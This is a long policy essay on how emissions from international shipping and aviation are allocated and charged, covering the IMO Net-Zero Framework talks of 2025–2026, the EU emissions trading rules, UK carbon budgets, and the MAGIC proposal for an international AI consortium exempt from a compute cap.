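Shipowners' payments for remedial units would go to a new IMO Net-Zero Fund without passing through any national budget. The fund would reward ships that use zero or near-zero-emission fuels and help developing countries with the transition. No state would have to add any of the ships' emissions to its national total.

### What one ship would owe

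Suppose a cargo ship burns about 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil in 2028. The fuel contains 400 million megajoules of energy and emits 93.3 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, the 2008 average, so the ship emits 37,320 tonnes that year.

According to Global Trade Magazine, the charge for missing the base target is the ship's gap to the target multiplied by the energy it used in the year and by the price. A diagram by Pellegrinelli indicates that a ship above the base target also owes the lower price on the band between the two targets.

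Above the base target: (93.3 − 89.568) × 400 million = 1,493 tonnes, at $380 = $567,000

Between the targets: (89.568 − 77.439) × 400 million = 4,852 tonnes, at $100 = $485,000

The owner would owe about $1.05 million, or $28 for each tonne of the ship's total emissions. The price table published with Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists low-sulphur fuel oil at about $830 a tonne across 20 ports, so the charge would add roughly 13 per cent to an $8.3 million fuel bill. That is about $105 per tonne of fuel oil, whereas CORSIA credits at current estimates would add about $12 to the price of a tonne of jet fuel.

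The same ship would owe $1.62 million in 2030 and, if prices stayed the same, $4.74 million in 2035, but the framework left prices after 2030 to be set later.

Cleaner ships could earn a lot by selling surplus units. A ship of the same size running on fuel with an intensity of 15 grams would earn surplus units for almost 25,000 tonnes in 2028, enough to cover the base-target shortfalls of sixteen ships like the first one. Those ships' owners would pay up to $380 per unit, the price the fund would charge them. But the fund would lose a payment for every unit they bought from a cleaner ship.

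The framework would not cap shipping's emissions. If the first ship sailed twice as far on the same fuel, its owner would pay twice as much but would not exceed any limit. Sea and Job, a maritime website, reported an expert assessment that the framework and the existing efficiency rules together would cut emissions to only about 10 per cent below their 2008 level, half the minimum reduction the IMO had set for 2030.

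### The votes of 2025

The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, helped design the framework. In August 2024, *Revised draft amendments to MARPOL Annex VI*, by the Bahamas, Liberia and ICS, combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions under the name "IMO Net Zero Framework". Pacific island states wanted a flat levy on every tonne of emissions. At $100 a tonne, that would have cost the ship in the example $3.7 million in 2028, three and a half times what it would owe under the framework.

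On 11 April 2025 the committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. China, India, Brazil and most EU members voted for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against. The United States had walked out of the talks that week, and Pacific islands abstained because they thought the deal was too weak.

Approval was only an early step. According to the IMO's questions and answers on the framework, the secretariat then circulates the text, the committee adopts it, and governments have a period in which to object. Adoption requires the support of two-thirds of the Annex VI Parties that vote. After that, Parties that do not object count as accepting the amendment. The resolutions in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025) apply this procedure to another Annex VI rule, which takes effect unless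 a third of the Parties object, or Parties with half the world's tonnage. The three biggest registries could therefore come close to blocking an amendment on their own. One of them, the Marshall Islands, is a Pacific island state that campaigned for the levy.

The committee met on 14 October 2025 to adopt the framework. Four days earlier, three members of the US cabinet warned that governments supporting it might face port fees, visa restrictions on crews, a ban on their ships in American ports and sanctions on officials. During the meeting, President Trump called the charge a tax and said the United States would not comply with it. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained instead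 of voting with the rest of the EU.

It's hard to prove that the American threats decided the vote, because governments seldom admit to giving in to pressure. But the motion would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it, and small states that depend on trade with the United States had obvious reasons to worry. The procedure also helped the framework's opponents, since an adjournment needs only a simple majority and they didn't have to show that a third of the Parties opposed the framework.

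### The talks of 2026

The committee's next regular session, MEPC 84, ran from 27 April to 1 May 2026, and nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework. One camp wanted to adopt it with minimal change, while the other favoured a "market readiness approach", which would tie the requirements to the supply of cleaner fuel. Lloyd's Register judged in its *MEPC 84 summary report* (2026) that a compromise was not possible at that stage. The committee scheduled two working-group meetings and planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December.

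*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported in September that the text had come through the first of these meetings largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it.

The second, in the last week of November, ended without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and produced a summary, but some states objected to formally recognizing it. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites researchers at University College London (UCL), who found that most of the states that spoke still backed a central fund, cash rewards for clean fuel and the two targets. The states that wanted a single target were mainly oil producers. Support had also grown for letting shipowners contribute directly to projects instead of paying into the fund.

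Several delegations also objected on legal grounds, arguing that mandatory contributions of any kind fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). If that were right, redesigning the charge would not be enough, and governments might need a new treaty. The objection is weakened by the fact that the Parties to a convention can amend it to cover something new. But a state that dislikes the charge could still cite the objection later as a reason not to comply.

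MEPC 85 opened in London on 30 November. On the first morning the IMO extended the session into 4 December, the day it had reserved for the vote on adoption, so no vote took place. According to Gao, Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said afterwards that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification. He also said he had not foreseen how drastically the international landscape would change.

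### The compromise outline

The session produced a three-page outline by the chair of the working group on greenhouse gases. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) quotes Dominguez telling delegates that the outline was "tangible progress" but "not agreed text".

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the two biggest changes. The first replaces the two sets of targets with a "single curve" that later splits into two. The outline does not specify when the curve would split or how steep it would be. If the single curve followed the old base target, with the $380 price, the ship in the example would owe $567,000 in 2028 instead of $1.05 million, and the fund would receive $485,000 less. An easier curve would further reduce the ship's payment and the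 fund's revenue. Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) notes that the outline reopens the targets for all of 2028 to 2035, and that delegates also discussed recognising wind power as a zero-emission source.

The second change is an "invest compliance option", based on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A shipowner that missed its target could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying the fund. The text allows "investments with returns", so an owner that owed a million dollars could buy a share in a fuel plant for that amount, keep it as an asset and possibly collect dividends. The penalty would then do little more than restrict how the company invests.

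Supporters of this option can argue that private investors might build fuel plants faster than a new UN fund could, and that owners would accept it more readily than a payment they never get back. But a delegate told Carbon Brief that investors would choose projects likely to make a profit, so small island states would benefit last. The option would also undo the bargain between equal treatment and help for poorer countries, which relied on a fund that could spend money where no investor would.

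Gao adds that negotiators are considering slower cuts at first and steeper ones later, with periodic reviews of whether enough fuel and technology are available. Such a schedule could still reach net zero by 2050, but it would allow more emissions along the way and leave the hardest decisions to later governments.

The committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April 2027, after a week of working-group talks, and MEPC 87 will run from 11 to 14 October. The adjourned session could resume the following week. MARPOL requires at least six months between circulating an amendment and adopting it, so if governments settle a text in April, it could just qualify for adoption in October. Acceptance and entry into force take at least another sixteen months, so the amendment could enter into force in early 2029 at the earliest. Under the outline, it would enter into force that year, and the first compliance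 period would start on 1 January 2030.

On this timetable, the charge will come too late for the first checkpoint in 2030, when emissions are supposed to be at least 20 per cent below 2008 levels. Shipowners would not pay for 2030 until the year was over. The owner in the example, who would have owed more than a million dollars for 2028 alone, will owe nothing for 2028 or 2029.

The future of the original framework is unclear. Dominguez said that the April talks would focus on the new text. According to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026), the approved version is technically still under consideration, but governments are unlikely to adopt it unchanged.

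### What governments and shipowners want

The United States objects mainly to the framework's carbon price. It has proposed a voluntary reward mechanism instead, and Ship & Bunker relayed reports in late November that the United States might accept a 2029 start if the deal had no carbon tax. The Maritime Executive cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

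Saudi Arabia shares the objection to mandatory payments and has an obvious interest in oil sales, since ships run almost entirely on oil. Its investment option is more constructive than its motion to adjourn, because it would still require a ship above the limit to spend something. The Maritime Executive also counts large flag states among the framework's opponents in December, a change from 2024, when two such states, Liberia and the Bahamas, proposed an emissions price.

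The EU supports a global price and already charges ships for some of their emissions, so it has less to lose than others if the IMO fails. China voted for the delay in 2025, but Carbon Brief lists it among the framework's supporters in December 2026. China builds more ships than any other country and would gain from orders for cleaner ones, but its exporters would bear part of the cost, which may explain why its position has varied.

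The framework already fell short of the levy that the Pacific islands had asked for. Tonga attached a statement to the draft outline, expressing "fundamental concern" and warning that the outline merely delayed the major disputes until the next session. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said his country was willing to pursue the matter in other forums, such as the International Court of Justice, whose 2025 advisory opinion found that states have a duty to regulate private emitters.

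Shipowners have been asking for a rule. ICS's *Support for adoption of IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025) urged the committee to adopt the framework so that it could enter into force in March 2027. A group of large tanker and bulk carrier owners publicly opposed it before the October meeting, but ahead of MEPC 85, 107 shipping organisations called for a workable global framework. "A global industry needs global rules," ICS secretary general Thomas Kazakos said on 4 December. He added that the IMO's measure must replace unilateral carbon prices, so that ships do not pay several times for the same emissions.

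The economic argument behind this is sound. Ships can easily avoid regional rules, and a fuel producer is more likely to invest if every ship has a reason to buy its product. The argument is less convincing as a reason for states to wait. If only the IMO may act, a minority that can stall the IMO can also stop everyone else from pricing ships' emissions. ICS partly avoids this problem by asking for regional charges to end only once the global measure is in force.

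Supporters of the framework disagree about what the delay means. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may trade away what they agreed in 2025 to reach consensus, while owners order more ships that will burn fossil fuel for decades. Tristan Smith of UCL was more hopeful in comments published by IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists. He took the delay as a sign that the more ambitious negotiators think a stronger deal is within reach and worth waiting for. So far, the framework's opponents have won two delays in fourteen months, and the text has become weaker.

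### Responsibility for a ship's emissions

A tanker can belong to a Greek company, fly the Liberian flag, take on fuel in Rotterdam and unload in Houston. The Netherlands reports the emissions from that fuel as a memo item, and none of the four countries adds them to its national total. Liberia certifies the ship's efficiency and collects its yearly fuel figures, and American officers can inspect the ship on arrival.

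Shipping has good emissions data, though they are less useful for allocation than aviation's. Each large ship reports its annual totals for fuel use, distance and hours at sea to its flag state, which passes them on to the IMO. The IMO does not publish these figures under the ship's name. Governments could use the data to divide emissions by registry but not by route, as ICAO's figures for pairs of states would allow for aviation.

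The binding limits on efficiency have probably made new ships cleaner than they would otherwise have been, although high fuel prices and slower sailing also account for some of the 33 per cent improvement in intensity. No binding rule limits the fleet's total emissions. The 2030 and 2040 checkpoints refer to that total but, like ICAO's 2050 goal, assign no share to any state.

Liberia has a legal duty to make sure that the tanker complies with MARPOL, but it doesn't have to make up for the tanker's emissions. Adopting the Net-Zero Framework would not change that, because the shipowner would owe the money to the fund.

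Shipping has an advantage over aviation's scheme in dealing with breaches. An airline that fails to cancel its CORSIA credits faces whatever penalty its own state has chosen. If a shipowner failed to buy remedial units, officers in any port could in principle detain the ship, and a day in port can cost an owner tens of thousands of dollars. For now, port officers have no such requirement to enforce, and the December outline may reopen the framework's enforcement mechanism, among other parts.

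## How the EU and the United Kingdom counted part of these emissions themselves

The EU and the United Kingdom acted without waiting for ICAO and the IMO. The EU has used its own law to charge airlines for part of their emissions since 2012, and shipowners since 2024. The United Kingdom decided to count its share of international aviation and shipping emissions in a national carbon budget that binds its ministers.

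The EU used its emissions trading system, which began with power stations and factories in 2005. Each year the EU issues a limited number of allowances, selling some and giving away the rest. A company must surrender one allowance for every tonne of CO2 it emits and can buy more from companies with some to spare. Airlines can buy from power companies, so the cap limits the system's total emissions, not aviation's alone. Airlines still need an allowance for every tonne the system covers, whereas CORSIA makes them offset only emissions above a baseline.

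### The law that covered every flight

A 2008 law extended the system to every flight to or from a European airport from January 2012, whatever the airline's nationality. An airline would have needed 158 allowances to fly from Paris to New York and about as many to fly back. At the 2012 price of roughly 7 euros per allowance, that came to 1,100 euros each way, or less than 5 euros a passenger on an aircraft carrying 250 people. Airlines also received most of their allowances free. Foreign governments objected more to Europe charging for emissions over other countries and the high seas than to the cost.

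The American airlines' trade association and three of its members challenged the law in London, and the High Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The airlines argued that on a flight from San Francisco to London, only about 9 per cent of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. On 21 December 2011 the court upheld the law. It reasoned that an aircraft at a European airport is fully within the EU's jurisdiction, so the EU may make use of its airports conditional on a charge calculated from the whole flight's emissions, including those over Canada and the Atlantic.

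The airlines also relied on Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, which required developed countries to work through ICAO. The court held that airlines could not enforce the article because it left states too much freedom over how and when to act. It also held that the Chicago Convention did not bind the EU, which is not a party to it. The court therefore did not decide whether Kyoto allowed states to bypass ICAO, or whether the charge breached the Chicago Convention. The judgment is least convincing on a treaty with the United States that exempts aircraft fuel from duties. The court held that the charge was not a fuel tax because its cost depends on the market price of allowances, but the number of allowances an airline needs rises directly with the fuel it burns.

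The dispute continued after the judgment. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part without government permission, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding up orders for long-haul aircraft. More than twenty governments met in Moscow that month and listed possible countermeasures. In November President Obama signed a law allowing the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply. Most airlines had meanwhile prepared to pay. By May 2012 only ten, eight Chinese and two Indian, had failed to submit their emissions data.

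Two weeks before Obama signed, the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by exempting flights beyond Europe, before any airline had surrendered an allowance for such a flight. According to law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, the EU presented this as support for the talks at ICAO. The EU has renewed the exemption several times since. ICAO did produce CORSIA, so the EU got something in return for the exemption, but far less than the charge on every tonne of emissions that it gave up.

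Emissions from flights within Europe have kept growing despite the charge on them. They rose by 15 per cent in 2024, according to the European Commission (2025), although this was partly because the system began to cover flights to and from the EU's remote territories.

### The Commission's proposal of July 2026

EU law gave the Commission until July 2026 to judge whether CORSIA was good enough. According to Euronews (2026), one test was whether it covered at least 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 17 July, states that participating countries fall short of 70 per cent and that ICAO has not strengthened the scheme. The Commission therefore proposed to charge, for four years from 2029, for flights from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein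 and Norway) to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt.

The table shows how much of a scheduled flight's emissions an airline has to cover under each version of the law.

| Flight | Law of 2008 | In force in 2026 | Proposed from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Rome | All | All | All |
| Paris to Istanbul | All | None | All |
| Istanbul to Paris | All | None | None |
| Paris to New York | All | None | None |
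| New York to Paris | All | None | None |

The circle includes Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan. Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) lists exemptions for airports whose flights from the area emit less than 15,000 tonnes a year, and for the least developed countries and small island states.

The Commission justifies the distance by citing the risk that passengers will switch to hubs outside Europe. On a trip from Paris to Singapore, the first flight carries a carbon price if the passenger changes planes in Frankfurt, but not in Dubai. Climate commissioner Wopke Hoekstra, quoted by S&P Global, added that quite a few countries subsidise their airlines in ways the EU does not. The circle also excludes the three countries whose resistance mattered most in 2012, which probably made the distance more attractive.

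The Commission would review CORSIA again in 2032. If it finds the scheme "ambitious, efficient and successful", the charge would again cover only flights within the area and departures to a few neighbours. GreenAir News reports that the review could also lead to the charge being extended to all departing flights. The SASHA Coalition's *EU ETS proposal*, a critical briefing by a group that campaigns for cleaner aviation, points out that the proposed text specifies only what happens if CORSIA passes the review.

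None of this is law yet. The Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026). The EU institutions hope to agree in the first quarter of 2027. *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* (Corry, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt insisted at an ICAO conference in Montréal that CORSIA remain the only charge on international flights. Türkiye warned that the cost could make its airlines less competitive.

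### Half of every voyage in or out

The EU brought cargo and passenger ships above 5,000 gross tonnes into its emissions trading system in January 2024, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring of the implementation of Directive 2003/87/EC in relation to maritime transport* (2025). The system counts all the emissions from a voyage between two EU ports, but only half if one port is outside the EU. The non-EU country can decide what to do about the other half. Shipping companies had to surrender allowances for 40 per cent of the counted emissions for 2024 and 70 per cent for 2025, and must do so for all of them from 2026.

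Suppose a ship that can carry 20,000 standard containers sails from Singapore to Rotterdam round the Cape of Good Hope. Puertos del Estado's *EU ETS Observatory* (2026), a study by Spain's state ports agency, estimates that the fuel costs about 1.6 million euros and the allowances another 476,000. At 80 euros an allowance, a price the agency uses elsewhere in the study, the figures are:

allowances needed = 476,000 ÷ 80 = 5,950

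emissions from the voyage = 5,950 × 2 = 11,900 tonnes

This is the equal-split version of the 1996 route rule, which the climate secretariat had thought would be difficult to apply to many ships. The EU avoided modelling fuel use by requiring every large ship that calls at its ports to monitor how much fuel it burns and have an independent verifier check the figures. Almost 12,000 ships reported their emissions for 2023.

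Shipping companies first had to surrender allowances under the EU ETS by 30 September 2025. The shipping consultancy Drewry's *First EU ETS shipping payment due 30 Sept* puts the covered emissions for 2024 at about 90 million tonnes, so at the 40 per cent rate companies owed roughly 36 million allowances. They had surrendered more than 99 per cent of what they owed by the deadline, according to the Commission report quoted in Agence Europe's *Emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen by 50% since 2005*. But Carbon Pulse's *Lost at sea* (2025) found that over 11 per cent of ship operators had failed to comply, more than triple the rate among other emitters. Both figures can be right if these operators were mostly small companies.

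A shipping company that surrenders too few allowances owes 100 euros for each missing tonne and still has to buy the missing allowances (Cyprus Mail, *Europe's shipping faces first EU ETS bill, Cyprus prepares for impact*, 2025). If it defaults two years in a row, EU countries can refuse entry to its ships. This sanction is heavier than any in CORSIA, and enforcing it requires only control of the ports.

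### Ships that changed their route

The charge depends on the last port before the EU and the first port after it, so an owner can reduce it by stopping at a port just outside the EU. If the ship from Singapore first unloads some containers at Felixstowe in England, only the crossing to Rotterdam counts, which is about 1 per cent of the distance. The owner then needs about 60 allowances instead of 5,950 and saves about 470,000 euros.

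The law guards against this in two ways. A stop counts only if the ship loads or unloads something there, and container ships' stops at two listed hubs, Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt, do not count. British ports are not on the list.

In March 2025 the Commission found no significant evidence of evasion, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of Emissions Trading System to maritime sector shows no significant evidence*. The Commission's data ended in September 2024, when shipowners were paying for only 40 per cent of covered emissions. The Spanish study uses data up to March 2026 and finds much larger changes. It weights each ship's calls by capacity and distance sailed, and on that measure British ports' share of northern Europe's long-distance container traffic rose from 16 per cent in 2022 to 34 per cent in 2026. Neither Britain's trade nor the number of containers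 transferred between ships there grew to match.

Some owners did not need to add a stop. In 2023 one service from Asia made its first and last northern European calls at Rotterdam, with a call at Felixstowe in between. By 2025 it called at the same ports but left from Felixstowe, so the voyage back to Asia no longer counted. Maersk's service between the United States and India used to call at Algeciras in Spain in both directions. The company moved one call to Tanger Med in late 2024 and dropped the other in 2025, which ended an annual carbon bill of 33 million euros. Puertos del Estado's *ETS Observatory* (2026), the full version of the study, reports that container transfers between long-distance services have halved at the EU's western Mediterranean hubs since 2023 and risen by 5 per cent at Tanger Med.

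Other causes are possible. Attacks in the Red Sea drove most container ships away from the Suez Canal just before the charge began, and shipping companies have since reorganised their alliances. Transport & Environment's *No room for evasion* found no clear evidence of new evasive stops in northern Europe or the western Mediterranean, and described the Red Sea disruption as a credible explanation for changes further east.

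The Red Sea does not explain everything, though. A ship coming round Africa reaches Piraeus in Greece before it reaches Port Said, yet Piraeus's share of eastern Mediterranean traffic fell from 34 to 13 per cent while Port Said became the leading port. In the Spanish agency's statistical model, carbon costs carry 76 per cent of the weight in explaining which services changed route. But the other costs in the model are fuel and port charges, so it cannot rule out the effect of new alliances. The agency also represents ports that are losing business. Some of the rerouting through Britain is very likely a response to the charge, but how much is uncertain.

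This uncertainty also affects the emissions figures. Emissions from ships in the system fell by about 3 per cent in 2025, according to the EU Directorate-General for Climate Action's *EU ETS cuts maritime emissions by 3% compared with 2024, EU says* (2026). The fall could have come from cleaner ships or from ships making their long voyages to Felixstowe instead of Rotterdam.

The EU could close much of this loophole by listing more ports. Puertos del Estado calculates that adding Felixstowe, London, Southampton and three ports in Egypt and Israel would raise the charge on traffic through them from 37 million to 355 million euros a year, if shipowners did not change their routes again. Listing ports does not help when the ocean-going ship never enters the EU and a smaller ship carries the containers the last few hundred miles. The Commission's proposal of July 2026 would tighten the rules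 on container ships' stops and extend the system to some smaller vessels.

### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 limits the country's emissions through five-year carbon budgets. The government sets each budget about twelve years ahead, with Parliament's approval and advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The Act left emissions from international aviation and shipping out of the count unless a minister made regulations to include them. Countries had not agreed how to divide these emissions, and a British share fixed in 2008 might have conflicted with a later agreement.

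Ministers had until the end of 2012 to include the emissions or explain to Parliament why they had not. The committee advised ministers to include them. In December 2012, a month after the Commission proposed to stop the clock, ministers deferred the decision, citing uncertainty over the EU's rules for flights. The Commission's proposal therefore delayed a reform that the United Kingdom could have made without any other country's consent.

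The Act did require ministers to take these emissions into account when setting budgets. In practice, they kept the first five budgets low enough to leave room for emissions from planes and ships within the 2050 target. Such a reserve is better than ignoring the emissions, but flights could emit more than the amount reserved for them without breaching a budget.

In April 2021 the UK government announced that the sixth carbon budget, 965 million tonnes for 2033 to 2037, would include international aviation and shipping. Parliament approved the budget level that June. Legally counting these emissions requires separate regulations under the Climate Change Act 2008.

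Britain allocates international aviation and shipping emissions by fuel sales, the simplest rule on the 1996 list. The government adds the emissions it already reports as a memo item to the total that the budget limits. The rule's usual weakness remains, because a ship carrying British imports adds nothing to the British figure if it refuels in Rotterdam.

These emissions came to roughly 45 million tonnes in 2019, more than four-fifths of them from aviation. If they stayed at that level, they would total 225 million tonnes over five years, or 23 per cent of the sixth budget. The Act required ministers to set the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, by the end of June 2026. In February 2025 the committee advised a limit of 535 million tonnes, again including international transport. The same 225 million tonnes would be 42 per cent of that budget. The rest would have to cover homes, farms and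 factories, so a government that wanted more flights would have to make deeper cuts elsewhere.

A minister who misses a budget faces no fine, but must tell Parliament how the government will make up the excess in later years. Campaigners can also sue before the government misses a budget. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets, including the sixth, did not satisfy the Act, and ministers had to write new ones. The duty depends on support in Parliament, which can change the law or approve a looser budget.

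### What a few governments could do alone

Negotiators in the 1990s thought governments had to settle together how to divide the emissions. The EU and Britain each chose a rule and applied it with data they could collect themselves. This shows that the route rule can work for ships and that a country can count its share without waiting for a global agreement.

*Aviation and maritime transport in a post 2012 climate policy regime* (Faber, Boon and colleagues, 2006) assumes that countries can take responsibility only for emissions they can control, and rates a rule that assigns emissions by route among its three best options. Ports and airports give a country that control, as the EU has shown by collecting almost everything shipowners owed.

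In their version, each country would add its share to its national total, but the EU uses the formula without that step. The shipping company pays for half of the 11,900 tonnes from the Singapore voyage, and neither Singapore nor the Netherlands adds any of them to its total. The EU's 2023 pledge under the Paris Agreement covers flights and voyages between its member states and departing flights to four neighbouring countries, but not the voyage from Singapore. The EU as a whole is therefore responsible for the emissions the pledge covers.

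Britain assigns responsibility more clearly than the EU does, because a minister has to answer for the total. But only a common rule would assign each tonne exactly once, since separate rules can count some emissions twice and miss others. If a ship refuels in Felixstowe and crosses to Rotterdam, Britain counts all of the emissions and the EU charges for half of them. If it refuels in Rotterdam before sailing back, Britain counts none and the EU again charges for half.

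### Double charging and retaliation

The main objection to regional rules is that they make companies pay twice. ICAO (2026) warned of this when the Commission published its proposal, and European airports agree. ACI EUROPE's *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026) warns of "an expanding patchwork of regional measures".

The Commission's reply is to let airlines deduct what they spend on CORSIA credits. Suppose a flight from Paris to Istanbul emits 25 tonnes. At the 2024 growth factor, the airline owes about four CORSIA credits, which together cost about 80 euros by recent estimates. If an allowance also costs 80 euros, the airline surrenders 24 allowances instead of 25 and pays a total of about 2,000 euros, the same as if CORSIA did not exist. The deduction addresses the complaint about paying twice, but not the complaint that the EU charge is about 25 times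 as high as the global one.

For ships, the equal split limits double charging. If Singapore charged for its half of the voyage to Rotterdam, the two charges would cover the whole voyage once. The IMO has no charge yet, and the Commission proposes to review the EU's if the IMO adopts one. The 2008 aviation law was more open to the objection of double charging because it covered the whole of every flight to or from Europe. Flights to Europe could be exempted if the country they left from adopted equivalent measures, but if the United States had copied the European law, airlines would have paid twice for every transatlantic flight.

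Retaliation is a more serious problem, and the events of 2012 showed that it can work. One reply is that the EU gave way before anyone had carried out the worst threats, and that a charge of 5 euros a passenger was hardly worth a trade war to either side. The shipping charge supports this reply. It covers half of the emissions from every voyage from Shanghai or Houston to Europe, and companies surrendered over 99 per cent of the allowances due for the first year. That would have been unlikely if China had barred its shipowners from paying, as it barred its airlines. But opposition can grow as charges rise, and the 5,000-kilometre circle suggests that the Commission still avoids a dispute with the largest countries over flights.

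Britain's carbon budgets have caused no comparable dispute, because counting the emissions doesn't require foreign companies to pay for them. An American airline that refuels at Heathrow owes nothing under the budget, but British ministers have to keep total emissions, including those from that fuel, within the limit.

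## Proposals for an international AI facility above a compute cap

Emissions from international flights and voyages stayed outside national totals because governments could not agree on how to divide them. The best-known proposal for a joint AI facility deliberately exempts it from the compute cap, because the facility would do work that the treaty forbids everyone else to do.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC's member states would outlaw all other training runs above a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. They would make cloud companies block larger runs and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out.

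Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a companion paper first written for Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, sorts training runs into three tiers:

- Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC may train.
- Between that level and a lower "danger threshold", a company must first convince a regulator that its system is safe. MAGIC certifies the regulator.
- Below the danger threshold, MAGIC imposes no rules.

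Miotti calls the top limit a "global compute cap", but it applies to each run separately, so MAGIC could carry out one run of 10^26 FLOP or fifty. The only restraint on the consortium would be its procedure, which is to start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to make them provably safe. It would move on to more capable models if that worked and stop if it didn't.

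A treaty with the 2023 threshold of 10^24 FLOP would now outlaw training runs that are routine for many companies. In 2023, Miotti described 10^24 FLOP as about the size of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold, and a few companies could train at 10^26, a hundred times the limit. If each of the 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide matched an H100, together they could perform 10^24 operations in under a minute.

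### Why one site, and who would check it

The first reason for a single site is that somebody has to watch each training run and be able to stop it, which is easier in one place than in many. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that inspecting a finished model is too late, because a system may gain dangerous abilities during training.

The second reason is competition. Safer methods probably reduce performance somewhat, so a developer who uses them loses to one who doesn't. A monopoly could work more slowly without losing to a competitor. The third reason is the risk of theft. The proposed site would be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore, and its staff would undergo background checks. Membership would also give states without large AI companies some influence over how AI develops and a share of the benefits.

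The paper concedes that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many laboratories with different ideas. It allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

The proposals contain much less detail on who would check the consortium. Signatories would verify each other's enforcement of the ban, but that verification covers states rather than the consortium. Miotti requires "compelling affirmative evidence" of safety before the consortium builds more powerful systems, with the consortium's own researchers and world leaders judging that evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency and suggest that an international auditor could complement their plan, but they give neither body the power to halt the consortium's work.

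Secrecy would make outside checks even harder. Staff would work in separate compartments, and the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from signatory countries. A member government could therefore share responsibility for a training run that its own experts were not allowed to examine.

The consortium would also enforce the compute cap on everyone else. It would set and revise the cap, and lowering it would enlarge the consortium's own monopoly. It would certify national regulators and maintain the means to shut down dangerous systems elsewhere.

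MAGIC would often have a good reason to lower the compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites historical trends suggesting that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP in late 2023 takes about 4 × 10^22 in late 2026. To keep the cap at the same level of capability, MAGIC would have had to cut it 27-fold in those three years, each time telling companies to stop work that MAGIC itself could continue. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a cut was necessary or self-serving. ICAO has a milder version of this conflict of interest, since it both approves carbon credits and helps to increase their supply.

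One argument for having the consortium also act as regulator is that the people who train the largest models would probably learn first which methods make small runs dangerous. A regulator without that knowledge might set the threshold far too high. But a separate regulator could have access to the consortium's findings.

### The dispute over exempting anyone

Critics object that the exemption contradicts the reason for the cap, which is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. If that is true, a system that escapes control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company's data centre.

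Opponents of exempting an international consortium from a compute cap argue that the exemption is hard to justify wherever the cap is set. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects and will ask why they can't. If it is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the consortium can't be sure either. A ban with no exceptions is also easier to defend in public. People may accept that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build, but they are less likely to accept that it is too dangerous for them and safe for somebody else.

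Scher and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 agreement, similarly say that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Miotti's own paper gives the critics some support. It would require companies to prove that their systems are safe, but it acknowledges that experts do not yet know how to do so. MAGIC would have to pass the same kind of test before it scaled up.

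Supporters of the consortium can answer that much of the danger comes from competition between laboratories. A laboratory with no rivals could spend years on one model, and some safety research may need models larger than the ban allows. An exemption for a cautious operator is easier to justify for AI than for aviation, because the risk of a training run can depend on who carries it out and how carefully, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it.

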